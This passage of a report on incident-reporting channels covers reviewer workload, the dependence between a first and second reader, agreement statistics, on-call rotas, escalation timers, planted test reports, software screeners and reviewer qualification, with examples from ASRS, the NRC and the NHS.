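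ASRS chooses reports for full analysis by topic as well as by how alarming they look. In 2021, according to Hooey, it fully processed every report about hazardous materials, drones or COVID-19, including 2,270 about COVID. It also removed the identifying details from every report about private flying, so that the FAA and industry groups could study them. Removing these details without a full analysis is a useful compromise for a channel with too few analysts. It takes some skill, but much less time than telephoning the reporter and coding the causes, and it lets other people look for patterns.

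### When the queue grows

Suppose a group of hospitals receives 300 reports a month and employs one reviewer, who takes 40 minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take 200 hours a month, but she has only 128, so she finishes 192 reports. The backlog grows by 108 a month and reaches almost 1,300 after a year. If she reviews reports in the order they arrive, a new one then waits nearly seven months.

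The same thing could happen faster at ASRS. If its analysts could handle only the 2023 average of 8,841 reports a month while 10,500 arrived, they would fall almost 20,000 reports behind in a year.

A channel can also have a long queue when its capacity matches its average load, because reports don't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of her time, the average number of reports waiting or in progress is:

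average number = u ÷ (1 − u)

This gives 4 reports when a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 100% the queue keeps growing. Real queues don't follow the model exactly, but a manager who plans to keep reviewers busy all the time will cause delays. Planning for about 80% also leaves some room for a surge. ASRS received 62% more reports in 2023 than in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet.

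Reviewers under pressure may rush through reports rather than let a backlog form. NHTSA's first screener kept up with hundreds of complaints a day by spending seconds on each, so a list of overdue complaints would have shown no problem. A manager should track the minutes spent per report as well as the age of the oldest one. If the minutes per report fall steadily while the number of reports rises, the channel is short of staff even though nothing is late.

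ASRS handles the pressure more openly, by varying how many reports it analyses in depth. It learns less from the reports it only screens, but at least somebody has read them.

### What a second reader adds

The two ASRS screenings in the table take 1,750 hours a month in total, so the second takes 875 hours, the work of about seven full-time people. The benefit to NASA depends on how often the second reader catches what the first one missed.

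If two readers each miss 10% of serious reports and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But the reports that the first reader misses are probably harder than average, so the second reader is likely to miss more than 10% of them.

Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants have a standard way to allow for this. It comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Guttmann and Swain, in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983), set out for the NRC. THERP estimates how often operators will fail at a series of tasks, and it raises the probability of a second failure when the first has already happened. If *k* is the second person's normal failure rate and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, then:

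chance that the second fails after the first has failed = a + (1 − a) × k

The handbook has five levels of dependence, each with its own value of *a*. With a miss rate of 10% for each reader, they give these results:

| Dependence | a | Second reader misses a report that the first missed | Both miss a serious report | Missed per 1,000 serious reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
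| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 14 or 15 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 23 |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 100 |

One reader would miss 100 of the 1,000. A second reader with high dependence on the first would catch 45 of those, half as many as an independent reader would, and costs the same. A third reader, equally dependent on the second, would reduce the misses to about 30, still three times as many as two independent readers would leave. Finding a different kind of second reader is therefore better than adding a third of the same kind.

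*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of *a* and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from an experiment in which students operated a simplified nuclear plant simulator. They counted how often a student who failed at one step also failed at a later one. In the eight pairs of steps they list, the dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on one or two double failures among 12 to 16 trials. Because every listed pair had at least one double failure, the list probably overstates the typical dependence. The same student also did both steps, whereas a channel uses two readers. The results are preliminary, and they are better evidence of how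 widely dependence can vary than of what value a channel should use.

A second reading also raises more false alarms if either reader can mark a report as serious. If 20 of 1,000 reports are serious and each reader wrongly marks 5% of the other 980, one reader raises 49 false alarms and two independent readers raise about 96. If the first reader misses 10% of the serious reports, the second can catch at most about two more. Whether that justifies investigating 47 more false alarms depends on what those two reports might help prevent.

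A channel can reduce the work of second readings by giving the second reader only the reports that the first has rejected, since the others will get attention anyway. This helps little if the first reader rejects 90% of reports, as NHTSA's did, but it halves the second reader's work if the first rejects half. The drawback is that the second reader then knows her colleague rejected each report.

### Why readers miss the same reports

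SPAR-H is a simpler method that borrowed THERP's approach to dependence. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that nuclear operators' errors are connected mainly when people share a mistaken understanding of what is happening. Someone who starts with the wrong explanation tends to fit new facts into it or dismiss them. This account also fits reviewers well.

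A second reading protects well against slips but much less against mistakes that come from beliefs the reviewers share. Suppose a tired reviewer skips the sentence in which a nurse mentions that the pump restarted itself. A second reviewer is no more likely than usual to skip it too. But if the first reviewer reads the sentence and concludes that the nurse must have pressed the wrong button, a second reviewer with the same training may well conclude the same.

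Whaley and Kelly list several conditions that strengthen a mistaken view, including missing or misleading feedback, time pressure and an event that resembles one people have often seen. Reviewers face all of these. They rarely hear what happened after they rejected a report, and most of the reports they read are familiar. An organisation's culture can also lead people to make related mistakes even if they work at different times and never meet.

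Whaley and Kelly disagree with THERP about how common dependence is. THERP treats it as normal between small tasks, such as pressing buttons, so analysts have to justify leaving it out. Whaley and Kelly think that larger, composite actions are usually independent, so analysts should have a compelling reason to include it. The NRC has since developed a model, published in 2021, for assessing how the first failure changes the situation in which people take the next action.

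THERP's presumption seems safer for a reporting channel, because both reviewers read the same few paragraphs by the same author. If the first officer in the taxiway example never mentions that the sign was unlit, neither reviewer can know it, however differently they think. A manager who has no measurements should assume at least moderate dependence, and high dependence if the two reviewers previously did the same job.

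New information is the best way to break the connection, according to Whaley and Kelly, provided that people don't explain it away. It can come from any source, and even an interruption can make someone look at a problem afresh. In a channel, this means that:

- The second reader should see the original report, without the first reader's decision or summary.
- She should have a different background, so that a former controller reads after a former pilot.
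- She should search for similar reports before she decides, because an older report may contain what this one lacks.
- If the report is vague and the potential harm is serious, one of them should telephone the reporter.

The telephone call is the only item on this list that can recover something the reporter left out.

### Measuring agreement

Managers often check reviewers by counting how often they agree, but the raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each mark 100 of 1,000 reports as urgent. They mark 60 of the same reports and both leave 860 unmarked, so they agree on 920, or 92%. If each had marked 100 reports at random, they would still have agreed on about 820, or 82%, because both leave most reports unmarked.

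A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this example, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but that label is only a convention. Here, each reviewer would overlook 40 of the 100 reports that the other thought urgent.

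Doctors who review medical records often do no better. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study (1991), pairs of physicians examined records from New York hospitals. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on whether treatment had injured the patient, but only 0.24 on whether negligence was involved. For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked trained physicians whether better care might have prevented patients' deaths. When one reviewer rated a death probably or definitely preventable, the next was about as likely to call it definitely not preventable as to agree.

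These physicians had whole medical records. A reviewer with a half-page incident report has less information but may also have an easier question to answer, such as whether somebody should look into the event. The studies suggest that reviewers will agree much more on what happened than on who was at fault or what would have prevented it. A screening form should therefore cover the event and what it could have led to, and leave blame and preventability for the full analysis.

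More agreement isn't always better. Suppose a manager gives two reviewers 200 old reports, mixed with ordinary ones, that she knows to have been serious. Each reviewer misses 20 of them, and 8 of those are the same reports. The second reviewer missed 40% of what the first missed, against a normal rate of 10%. Yang and Park's version of the THERP formula turns this into a degree of dependence:

a = (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.33, or 33%

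This falls between moderate and high. Kappa for the same 200 reports is also 0.33, and the two numbers always match when both reviewers miss the same share of serious reports. High agreement on a mixed set of reports may mean that both reviewers are good, but when every report is serious, it means that they miss the same ones.

Even with a test of this size, the true dependence could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%, because the first reviewer missed only 20 reports. Small channels will rarely have 200 suitable old reports, but they can pool reports with other organisations or add a few each year.

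### Deputies and rotas

A reviewer who works 220 days a year is absent for the other 145. Most organisations name a deputy to cover those days, but this helps less than it seems to.

About 104 of the 145 days are weekend days and another eight or so are public holidays. A deputy who works ordinary office hours is away on those days too, so about 110 days a year still have no cover. The deputy can cover only the other 33 days or so, when the reviewer is on holiday, ill or training.

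He will also be away on some of the 33 days. If each of them misses 13% of working days independently, both will be away on about four days a year. The actual number will be higher, because people with children take holidays at the same time and colleagues infect each other. The same calculation applies to two readers who make the same mistakes.

One person working eight hours on 220 days covers 20% of the hours in a year, and a deputy raises that to about 23%. This is enough if all the reports can wait until Monday. Otherwise, the channel needs a rota in which somebody is always on call. With five people, each would be on call for 73 days a year. Unlike the NRC's duty officers, the person on call need not sit at a desk, but they must be able to open the inbox from home and have the authority to wake somebody up.

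For a small channel, covering the rota can require more reviewers than the workload does. Suppose a channel gets 100 reports a month. Screening each report twice, at ten minutes a time, takes about 33 hours, and fully analysing ten of them, at four hours each, takes 40. The total of about 73 hours is a little over half of one person's time. But if urgent reports may arrive at night, the channel still needs about five people who can take turns on the rota. They can have other jobs if they can leave them when a report comes in. At ASRS, the workload determines the number of reviewers, because the programme needs no night cover and reading the reports is enough to occupy a large staff.

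European medicines law puts one person in charge of a company's safety monitoring and requires cover for that person. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a company that sells medicines in the EU must at all times have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. This person must live and work in the EU and must set up and maintain the company's monitoring system. The European Medicines Agency's guidance also requires this person to be the regulators' 24-hour contact, with back-up arrangements for absences. The company must describe these arrangements in a master file that inspectors can ask to see.

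The qualified person may delegate tasks but remains responsible for the system. In a large company she has to delegate, because no one person could read every side-effect report. This is close to what the FDA and NHTSA needed when they failed, with one person responsible and several able to do the work. The weakness is that a back-up may be named in the file but unavailable. An inspector can test this by calling the listed number on a Sunday when the qualified person is on holiday.

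### Timers and test reports

A rota works only if the person on call notices the report. The usual safeguard is a timer that starts when the report arrives and alerts someone else if nobody responds. For an urgent report, the system might call the reviewer on duty at once, a deputy after 15 minutes and a manager after 30. For an ordinary report, it might wait a working day between steps.

If each of the three people responds in time 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will miss one urgent report in 1,000. If their failures are highly dependent, all three will miss about one in 33. They could all fail together because they use the same telephone app, for example, or are at the same annual dinner. The last call should therefore use a different telephone network and go to somebody outside the team.

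The timer should stop only when a person takes responsibility by name. If opening the message stops it, no alarm will sound when a reviewer reads the message and forgets it. A second timer should run until somebody makes a decision. At Services Australia, an hourly alarm on the inbox would have saved at most 36 hours, but a second timer with a deadline for contacting the sender could have saved most of the 11 days that followed.

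Escalation has to be rare enough for people to take it seriously. If a manager gets 20 alerts a week and 19 concern routine reports that somebody acknowledged late, she will start to ignore the alerts. It is better to give most reports a long deadline and reserve short deadlines for a few clearly defined types.

A timer can't help with a report that never reaches the system, so the channel's owner can send test reports from outside and check that a reviewer receives them. A weekly test finds a broken web form or an expired email address within seven days. Without one, the owner might take months to notice, because an empty inbox could also mean that nobody has sent a report.

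Tests are much worse at finding occasional losses. If a channel loses one report in 100, twelve monthly tests have only an 11% chance of revealing the problem. A monthly test would probably not have found the complaint that an FDA employee archived by mistake. Comparing lists with the sender is the better check for such errors.

Owners can also plant realistic reports of serious events to see whether reviewers recognise them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The number of tests again limits what they can show. A reviewer who misses 10% of serious reports still has a 28% chance of passing 12 tests in a row. A reviewer would have to pass 29 in a row before a manager could be 95% confident that she misses less than 10%.

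Planted reports carry some risk. A reviewer may believe one and telephone a hospital or ground an aircraft, so somebody who knows about the test must be able to stop the response at any hour. The owner must also keep planted reports out of the statistics. Reviewers should know that tests happen, though not when. If they discover the tests by accident, they may start to treat strange reports, which are often the most important, as tests.

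### Software as a reader

Reading reports takes many hours, so managers will want software to do some of it. When NASA asked for comments on ASRS in 2025, one commenter recommended large language models for summarising reports and understanding the safety issues in them. *Project AVIAN-S* made a similar case for software that labels the factors in each report, because experts have to label them by hand and there are too few experts.

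The software's effect on safety depends heavily on its place in the review process. Suppose a program misses 20% of serious reports and a human reviewer misses 10%.

| Arrangement | Serious reports missed |
|---|---|
| Human reads everything, no software | 10% |
| Human reads everything; software can also mark a report as serious; independent errors | 2% |
| The same, with high dependence | 6% |
| Software rejects reports first; human reads only the rest | 28% |

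In the last row, the software throws out 20% of the serious reports and the human then misses a tenth of the remaining 80%. Using the program as a gate therefore almost triples the misses, although the same program removes most of them when used as a second reader. The gate also saves the most money, so a manager with a small budget will be tempted to use it.

A safer way to save time is to use the software to set the order in which people read reports. If it ranks a serious report too low, somebody will still read it, but late. This doesn't reduce the total reading, and if reviewers never reach the bottom of the pile, the ranking has in effect filtered out the reports there.

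A vendor's accuracy figure can hide missed serious reports. If 1% of ASRS's 10,500 monthly reports were serious, a program that marked every report as trivial would be right 99% of the time and miss all 105. A buyer needs to know what share of serious reports the program missed and how many serious reports were in the trial. A program that missed none of 30 serious reports could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 serious reports with no misses.

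A program that does well on ASRS's public database may do worse on raw reports, some of which are misspelt, rambling or incomplete. The database is a convenient source of test material because it is large and free, but it contains only the reports that analysts selected, after they had removed names, checked details by telephone and assigned standard codes. A program trained on the analysts' past choices will also tend to repeat their oversights.

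A program used as a second reader is less independent of the human reviewer than it first appears. Both work from the same text, and the program may have learned from the reviewer's own decisions. It should still catch many slips, because it doesn't get tired. If the reviewer reads only the program's summary, her reading depends almost entirely on the program's, because she can't notice a detail that it left out.

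A shared model could also create a new single point of failure. Suppose 50 hospitals buy the same screening program, and it classifies a new kind of pump fault as a user's mistake. Each hospital sees only one or two rejected reports, which doesn't look unusual. Among 50 human screeners, some would probably have been suspicious, and one warning could have alerted the rest. Running the same model twice with different instructions offers limited protection, since both runs are likely to make the same mistake. An outage at the company that supplies the model could also stop screening at all 50 hospitals at once.

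Despite these problems, automated screening may be better than a tired person with seconds for each report. A channel in NHTSA's position could gain a lot from a program that checks every complaint against earlier ones about the same part. But people should read a random sample of what the software rejects. If they read 300 of the 9,000 reports rejected in a month and find three serious ones, then about 1% of the rejected reports are serious, which would mean about 90 serious reports lost that month.

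### Sagan's objection

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons why adding guards might not make nuclear facilities more secure. A new guard might be a thief or a saboteur. Each guard might take less care because he expects the others to be watching. Managers who feel safer might take more risks.

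A second reader in a reporting channel is another person who could leak a reporter's name. Both readers may skim, each trusting the other to read carefully. A manager who knows that every report is read twice may also decide that each reader can handle twice as many reports.

The second of these can cancel the benefit. In the THERP example, one careful reader misses 10% of serious reports. Two independent readers could each become careless enough to miss 31% and together still do slightly better than the careful reader alone. With high dependence, the pair does worse than one careful reader, at twice the cost, once each misses more than about 17%. A small drop in effort is enough to cause that.

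Supporters of second readings can reply that a channel has more control over its readers than Sagan's argument suggests. It can limit leaks by removing the reporter's name before the second reading, although this may also remove a detail that matters, such as the airport. It can protect the time readers have for each report, so that a second reading isn't used to justify a bigger workload. And it can record each reader's decision separately, so that both remain accountable for their own.

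These replies are good, but they depend on managers acting on them, and Sagan's point was partly that organisations under pressure often don't. The risk of shirking is at least easy to test. The people running the channel can randomise the reading order and not tell reviewers who is reading first. If they do tell them, they should compare each reviewer's results when reading first and when reading second. A reviewer who misses 8% of planted reports when she reads first and 20% when she reads second is relying on her colleague.

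## Qualifying the reviewers

A second reader adds little if neither reader can recognise a serious report. Nuclear, aviation and medical organisations therefore limit who may judge reports, but their standards differ widely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives a new risk analyst up to two years to qualify, while England's NHS asks the people who lead its reviews of patient safety incidents to complete two days of formal training.

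A complete programme lists the decisions reviewers will make, sets entry requirements, trains reviewers and supervises their first reviews. It then examines them, authorises them to work alone, renews that authorisation at intervals and keeps comparing their judgements with other people's. The NRC comes closest to doing all of this.

### Listing the decisions

A qualification programme for safety reviewers should start from the decisions they will make, because the job title could describe someone who forwards emails or someone who decides whether a reactor keeps running. When the NRC redesigned its training for resident inspectors, who work at the plants, it analysed the job and listed the critical tasks. NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) explains that trainees must show they can perform each task to a set standard.

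In an afternoon, a group of hospitals could list the decisions its reviewer might make: whether a report needs action tonight, which specialist should read it, whether the law requires the hospital to report the event, and whether to close the file. Beside each decision, the group should write down what harm a mistake would do and who would notice it. If the reviewer picks the wrong specialist, the report is delayed by a day or two before he sends it back. If she wrongly closes a report, perhaps nobody will look at it again, so reviewers need stronger qualifications to close reports than to route them.

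At American nuclear plants, an operating experience coordinator with experience and training judges whether another plant's event matters locally. If a condition report casts doubt on safety equipment, a senior operator on shift decides whether the equipment can still do its job, a question the industry calls operability. The senior operator must hold a personal licence from the NRC. If the equipment can't do its job, the plant's licence usually gives the operators a fixed time to repair it or shut down the reactor.

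Under the FDA's device reporting rule, 21 CFR 803.20, a hospital or manufacturer can leave an event unreported if "a person who is qualified to make a medical judgment" would reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to it. Manufacturers can also leave out a malfunction if such a person would reasonably conclude that a recurrence was unlikely to cause death or serious injury. The rule names professions that count, including nurses and biomedical engineers, but requires no minimum experience, training in screening reports or test, so a nurse in her first month qualifies.

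### Entry requirements

ASRS qualifies its analysts mainly by experience. NASA's *About Our Staff* describes them as experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, with more than 100,000 flight hours between them. A combined total is a poor measure of any one analyst's experience, so the ten-year minimum that Hooey gave is a more useful standard. NASA recruits in the same way for its railway reporting system, and NASA's *Report Processing* says that its analysts have decades of experience.

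A former controller understands a pilot's shorthand and knows what to ask on the telephone, and pilots may speak more freely to someone who has done similar work. Recruiting this way also saves money, because airlines, the armed forces and the FAA have already spent years training and testing these people.

British nuclear companies look for a similar background. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's good practice guide, *Operating Experience and Learning* (2015), says that people who review outside events should have considerable technical experience in the industry. They should also know their own site's procedures and technology, how to investigate an event, and which colleagues are experts in what. Without that last kind of knowledge, an engineer who is new to the site may recognise a dangerous pump fault but send the report to a manager who has never dealt with pumps.

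The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices turns experience into a formula. Article 15 requires a manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance, whose duties include making sure that the company reports serious incidents. This person needs one of two things:

- a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant scientific subject, plus one year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices; or
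- four years of such experience without the degree.

An inspector can check this in minutes from a CV and a certificate, which is an advantage. But a lawyer who has never seen an infusion pump in use can meet the standard, and the regulation doesn't require her to show that she can tell a reportable incident from a trivial one.

In European aviation, Regulation 376/2014 requires each organisation to designate one or more people to collect, evaluate and analyse reports, and to let them do so independently. The organisation decides what those people must know. This suits an industry in which the same rule covers a large airline and a small repair shop, but it means that outsiders cannot judge a designated person's skill from her title.

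### Training a senior reactor analyst

The NRC's senior reactor analysts estimate how much an event or inspection finding raised the risk of damage to a reactor core. *Senior Reactor Analyst Training and Qualification Program* (NRC, 2023) sets out their qualification programme, the most detailed example here. That version was still current on 28 August 2026, according to the contents list of the agency's inspection manual (NRC, 2026).

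Candidates normally have long experience as inspectors. Any who have not qualified as inspectors must also do that, preferably first. Candidates get a temporary promotion, which the NRC can revoke if they don't finish qualifying within two years.

Besides training in reactor technology, she takes nine courses. They cover:

1. Bayesian inference, a way of updating an estimated failure rate as new data arrive
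2. how to model the ways a system can fail
3. human reliability
4. assessing the risk from actual events
5. how the NRC uses risk assessment in regulation
6. SAPHIRE, the software used for the calculations
7. advanced use of SAPHIRE
8. external events, such as earthquakes
9. how a severe accident progresses, or a broader course on reactor safety

If she took any of these more than three years earlier, she and her managers must consider whether she should repeat it. She also completes 17 units of private study and discusses them with a qualified analyst.

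The candidate then spends two months at headquarters, in the branch that oversees risk assessment, and two months in a regional office other than her own. The NRC can excuse her from most parts of the programme if she has equivalent experience, but not from the regional rotation. There she has to assess new events and findings, advise the region's managers and explain the risks to inspectors who may disagree with her.

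Few channels have the resources for all this, but the hospital group could still adopt the rotations, for example by sending a new reviewer to another hospital for two weeks. She would see reports that her own hospital rarely gets and learn which of its habits other hospitals don't share.

Other programmes require much less. The British guide recommends that each organisation analyse what training its people need, including training in using the reporting system, investigating events and spotting trends. It also describes volunteers who look for relevant events and tell their own teams about them. At Wylfa, a nuclear power station in Wales, these volunteers made up about 10% of the workforce. They needed some training and coaching, but far less than someone who can reject a report for the whole site.

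The American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees* suggests that the airline, union and FAA members of the committees that review pilots' reports train together and read the programme's rules line by line. If each side learned the rules separately, the members might discover only during a difficult case that they understood "intentional disregard for safety" differently. The advice comes from a 12-month study of committees that the FAA had identified as high-performing. The study had no weak committees for comparison, so it could not show which of the recommended habits improved performance.

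### The first reviews

A trainee needs to practise on real reports while someone can still correct her mistakes. The NRC's inspectors therefore gain authority in stages. After basic certification, an inspector may do limited tasks under close supervision, and she must qualify fully before she can do the whole job independently. A technical expert who has never qualified as an inspector can help with an inspection, but only under a fully qualified inspector. This rule would suit a reporting channel that occasionally needs a toxicologist or a software engineer.

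The NRC allots trainee senior reactor analysts a total of 80 hours for four supervised tasks. In one, the trainee makes the early screening decisions herself from a finished case file, then compares her results with the original inspectors'. During her headquarters rotation, she also analyses at least three past events and discusses any differences from the published results with an experienced analyst.

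These are excellent exercises for any channel, because old reports are free to use and a mistake harms nobody. But the NRC's instructions have the trainee read the completed case file before she makes her own "independent" decision, so she may already know what the inspectors concluded. A channel that copies this exercise should remove the old decision from the file first.

Airline committees can use a simpler method suggested by the American Institutes for Research, in which new members shadow existing ones and observe other committees before they vote. Members' alternates need the same preparation. The institute recommends calling them in when a committee can't agree, since a fresh view may help, but an alternate who has never attended a meeting would have to learn the procedure during a dispute.

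It is better to end close supervision of a trainee after a set number of difficult reports than after a set number of weeks. If a supervisor reads every report the trainee rejects in the first month and finds no mistakes, the reason may be that few serious reports arrived. When 2% of a channel's reports are serious, a trainee who reads 100 reports will see about two serious ones. The supervisor can use old reports to make up the required number of difficult ones.

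### Examining and authorising

The NRC uses written and oral examinations. Most courses that end in a written examination have a pass mark of 70%. A trainee who fails can study the material she got wrong and take another examination on it.

After finishing the coursework and supervised tasks, most inspectors take an oral exam, usually about two hours long, before a board of at least three people. The candidate's immediate supervisor can't chair the board. The NRC discourages long questioning about technical facts and tells boards to use scenarios to find out how the candidate would use her knowledge. If the board finds weaknesses, it can have her work on them and then examine her again, with at least one of the original members present. It can also recommend against giving her another chance.

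At least two members of a senior reactor analyst's board must be practising analysts. They read her main pieces of work beforehand and question her on her role, the principles of risk analysis, how to explain risk, and the NRC processes that use it.

An oral board can test things that a written paper can't, such as whether a candidate changes her mind when an examiner adds a new fact. But three colleagues can cover only a few scenarios in two hours, and they may favour someone who is confident and articulate. The NRC's newer programme for resident inspectors replaces the discussion with a practical assessment closer to the job, in which candidates perform selected tasks under pressure in a simulated setting.

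Senior operators face a stricter test because their decisions affect a running reactor. The NRC's examination standards require them to answer 100 written questions, 25 of them on the senior operator's own duties. They need 80% overall and at least 70% on those 25, so good marks in basic physics can't make up for poor judgement. They must also pass an operating test that includes simulator exercises.

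In its 2022 standards, NHS England asks anyone leading a response to a patient safety incident to have at least two days' formal training and experience of incident response, but it sets no national examination. A hospital trust that has to find dozens of leads among busy staff couldn't send each of them on a two-year programme, but it could give them all the same three old cases at the end of the second day and see who missed the important points.

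Someone senior then has to authorise the successful candidate in writing. A regional administrator or director certifies each NRC inspector, and the agency keeps the memorandum as proof. A reporting channel's certificate should list the decisions the reviewer may make alone, and the reviewer should sign it. Requiring a signature would have alerted the members of the NRC's diesel groups who did not know they were members.

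### Staying qualified

Qualifications should expire unless the holder renews them, because equipment changes and reviewers forget things and pick up habits from the people they work with.

In *Maintaining Qualifications* (2025), the NRC expects every inspector to take annual refresher training on the agency's oversight process, partly to keep inspectors in different regions consistent. Operations inspectors also need at least 72 hours of technical training in every three-year cycle, and 36 of those hours must include a simulator course. The cycle runs to the end of the calendar year, so an inspector who finishes a refresher in January 2024 can wait almost four years, until December 2027, to take the next one. The NRC accepts this because supervisors also observe inspectors at work.

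If an inspector misses her refresher training, her supervisor must judge whether she is still proficient. If he says she is, she can keep working independently while he asks for an extension, and a regional division director can grant up to a year. This lets a good inspector keep working when she missed the training because the course was full. But a supervisor who is short of inspectors has a reason to find her proficient, so organisations that copy this rule for their reporting channels should have someone from another team judge whether a reviewer is still proficient.

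Federal rules require senior operators to practise regularly as well as train. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must work at least 40 hours under another operator's direction before returning to the job. Operators also take an annual operating test and, within each requalification cycle of up to two years, a comprehensive written examination.

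The practice rule is the most useful one to adopt for deputies, who may go months without screening a report. The NHS has a milder version that asks people who lead incident responses to contribute to at least two a year. Two responses are enough to remind someone of the procedure but too few to show whether their judgement has slipped.

Calibration can catch that sort of drift between examinations. The American Institutes for Research suggests that airline committees set aside one meeting a year to review the rules and their own process, because long-standing members may adopt bad habits without noticing. A larger channel could also have each reviewer screen the same ten reports alone once a month, then have the group discuss the two or three that divided them most. The reviewers should keep their original answers on file and use the discussion to improve the written guidance. If they just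 learn to agree with the most senior person, they will all start to miss the same reports.

### Does experience or training make better reviewers?

ASRS chooses people for their experience, while the NRC requires experience and then tests skill. Little research compares the two approaches in incident reporting, but studies of similar work suggest that experience alone is not a reliable sign of skill.

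In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2009), Paul Spengler and colleagues combined 75 studies of 4,607 mental health clinicians. More experienced clinicians made more accurate judgements, but the difference was only 0.12 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average more experienced clinician was more accurate than about 55% of the less experienced ones, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

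Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reached a gloomier result in *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (2005). Of 62 evaluations of doctors, 32 found that performance fell with years in practice on every outcome measured, and only one found that it rose on every outcome. Performance may fall because doctors who qualified long ago learned older methods, which is a good argument for refresher training.

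These studies tested whether more years of experience made people who already had professional training better, so neither paper shows that a novice could replace a veteran pilot at ASRS. The results support a minimum level of experience, such as NASA's ten years, but give little reason to prefer thirty years to fifteen.

The evidence for training is stronger. In frame-of-reference training, people rate examples, compare their ratings with an expert's and discuss the differences. Sylvia Roch and colleagues combined the available studies in *Rater Training Revisited* (2012) and found that this training improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation, enough to put the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. The NRC's exercises with old events work similarly. But the studies Roch and colleagues combined mostly concerned ratings of job performance, not reports of accidents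 and near misses.

*Effects of Training on Quality of Peer Review* (2004) reports a trial at the medical journal *BMJ* that comes closer to the reviewer's task of finding something serious in a text. Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into papers, sent them to the journal's reviewers, and randomly assigned the reviewers to a workshop, a self-study package or no training. On the first paper after the training, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.1 major errors, and the two trained groups found about 3.0 and 3.1. Six months later, the researchers could no longer detect a clear benefit.

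Training raised detection by more than 40%, but the trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the major errors. The training was short, and its effect might have lasted longer with a longer course and more practice. Still, an organization that trains its channel's reviewers once and never tests them again has no good reason to expect the effect to last.

Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to assign a channel's reviewers at random to different training and count the serious reports each group misses. The NRC reviews the results of its oral boards at least once a year to see whether the training works. Those results can show which subjects candidates find hard, but not whether the people who passed later made better decisions. A channel could collect better evidence within a couple of years by planting reports of known seriousness among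 those its reviewers handle.

### Independence

A skilled reviewer can still be the wrong person to judge a particular report. For example, she may have installed the pump involved, written the procedure or recently worked for the pump's manufacturer.

Under the NHS standards, people involved in an incident, and those who directly manage them, should not lead the response to it. US federal ethics rules generally bar an employee from a matter involving a company she worked for during the previous year if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless her agency authorises her to take part. Friendships and professional pride can last much longer than a year, but a longer ban would exclude many of the people who know the equipment, especially in an industry with only a few manufacturers.

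An expert with a conflict of interest can usually give evidence without making the decision. If a former employee of the manufacturer is the only person who understands the pump's alarm, the reviewer should ask him how it works and record his answer, and someone else should decide whether the report is serious. The FDA's rule is less strict and lets a manufacturer's own employee decide.

Everyone in a small organisation may have a conflict of interest. The British nuclear guide suggests that companies lend each other staff for their periodic reviews of operating experience, and says that outsiders often see problems that local staff overlook. The same arrangement would work for individual reports. Two hospitals could agree to screen reports about each other's safety teams, provided they first settle the rules on patient confidentiality.

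Reviewers also need protection from their managers. The EU's medical device regulation requires that the person responsible for compliance suffer no disadvantage within the company for doing the job properly. This won't stop a manager from treating that person badly, but it gives them a legal argument if the manager demotes them after they report an expensive fault.

Managers still need some power to overrule reviewers, who make mistakes and may not know what else is happening. At the NRC, a senior reactor analyst presents her assessment to a review panel, which can challenge it. An employee who believes the agency made the wrong decision can file a formal differing opinion and have people outside her chain of command examine it.

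A smaller channel could make it easier to raise a report's urgency than to lower it. Anyone with access to a report should be able to raise its urgency, as Entergy's managers could when they changed a B to an A. Lowering the urgency or closing the file against the reviewer's advice should require approval from another qualified person with no stake in the result. That person should write down the reason, and the reviewer's original decision should stay in the file. This will create some unnecessary work, but it will stop a manager from burying an awkward report without someone else's approval.

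### A qualification matrix

The matrix below shows how the hospital group might apply these rules. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not research findings, and the group should change them as it learns how its reviewers perform.

| Role | May decide alone | Entry | Training and supervised work | Test | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake clerk | Whether to call the reviewer on duty at once | Can use the system and write clearly | Half a day; 20 practice reports | Log ten test reports, including two urgent ones | Every year |
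| Screener | Urgency, and which analyst gets the report | Five years in clinical work or equipment safety | Three days; 100 reports alongside a qualified screener | Old reports with known answers | Some known reports each year; full test every three years |
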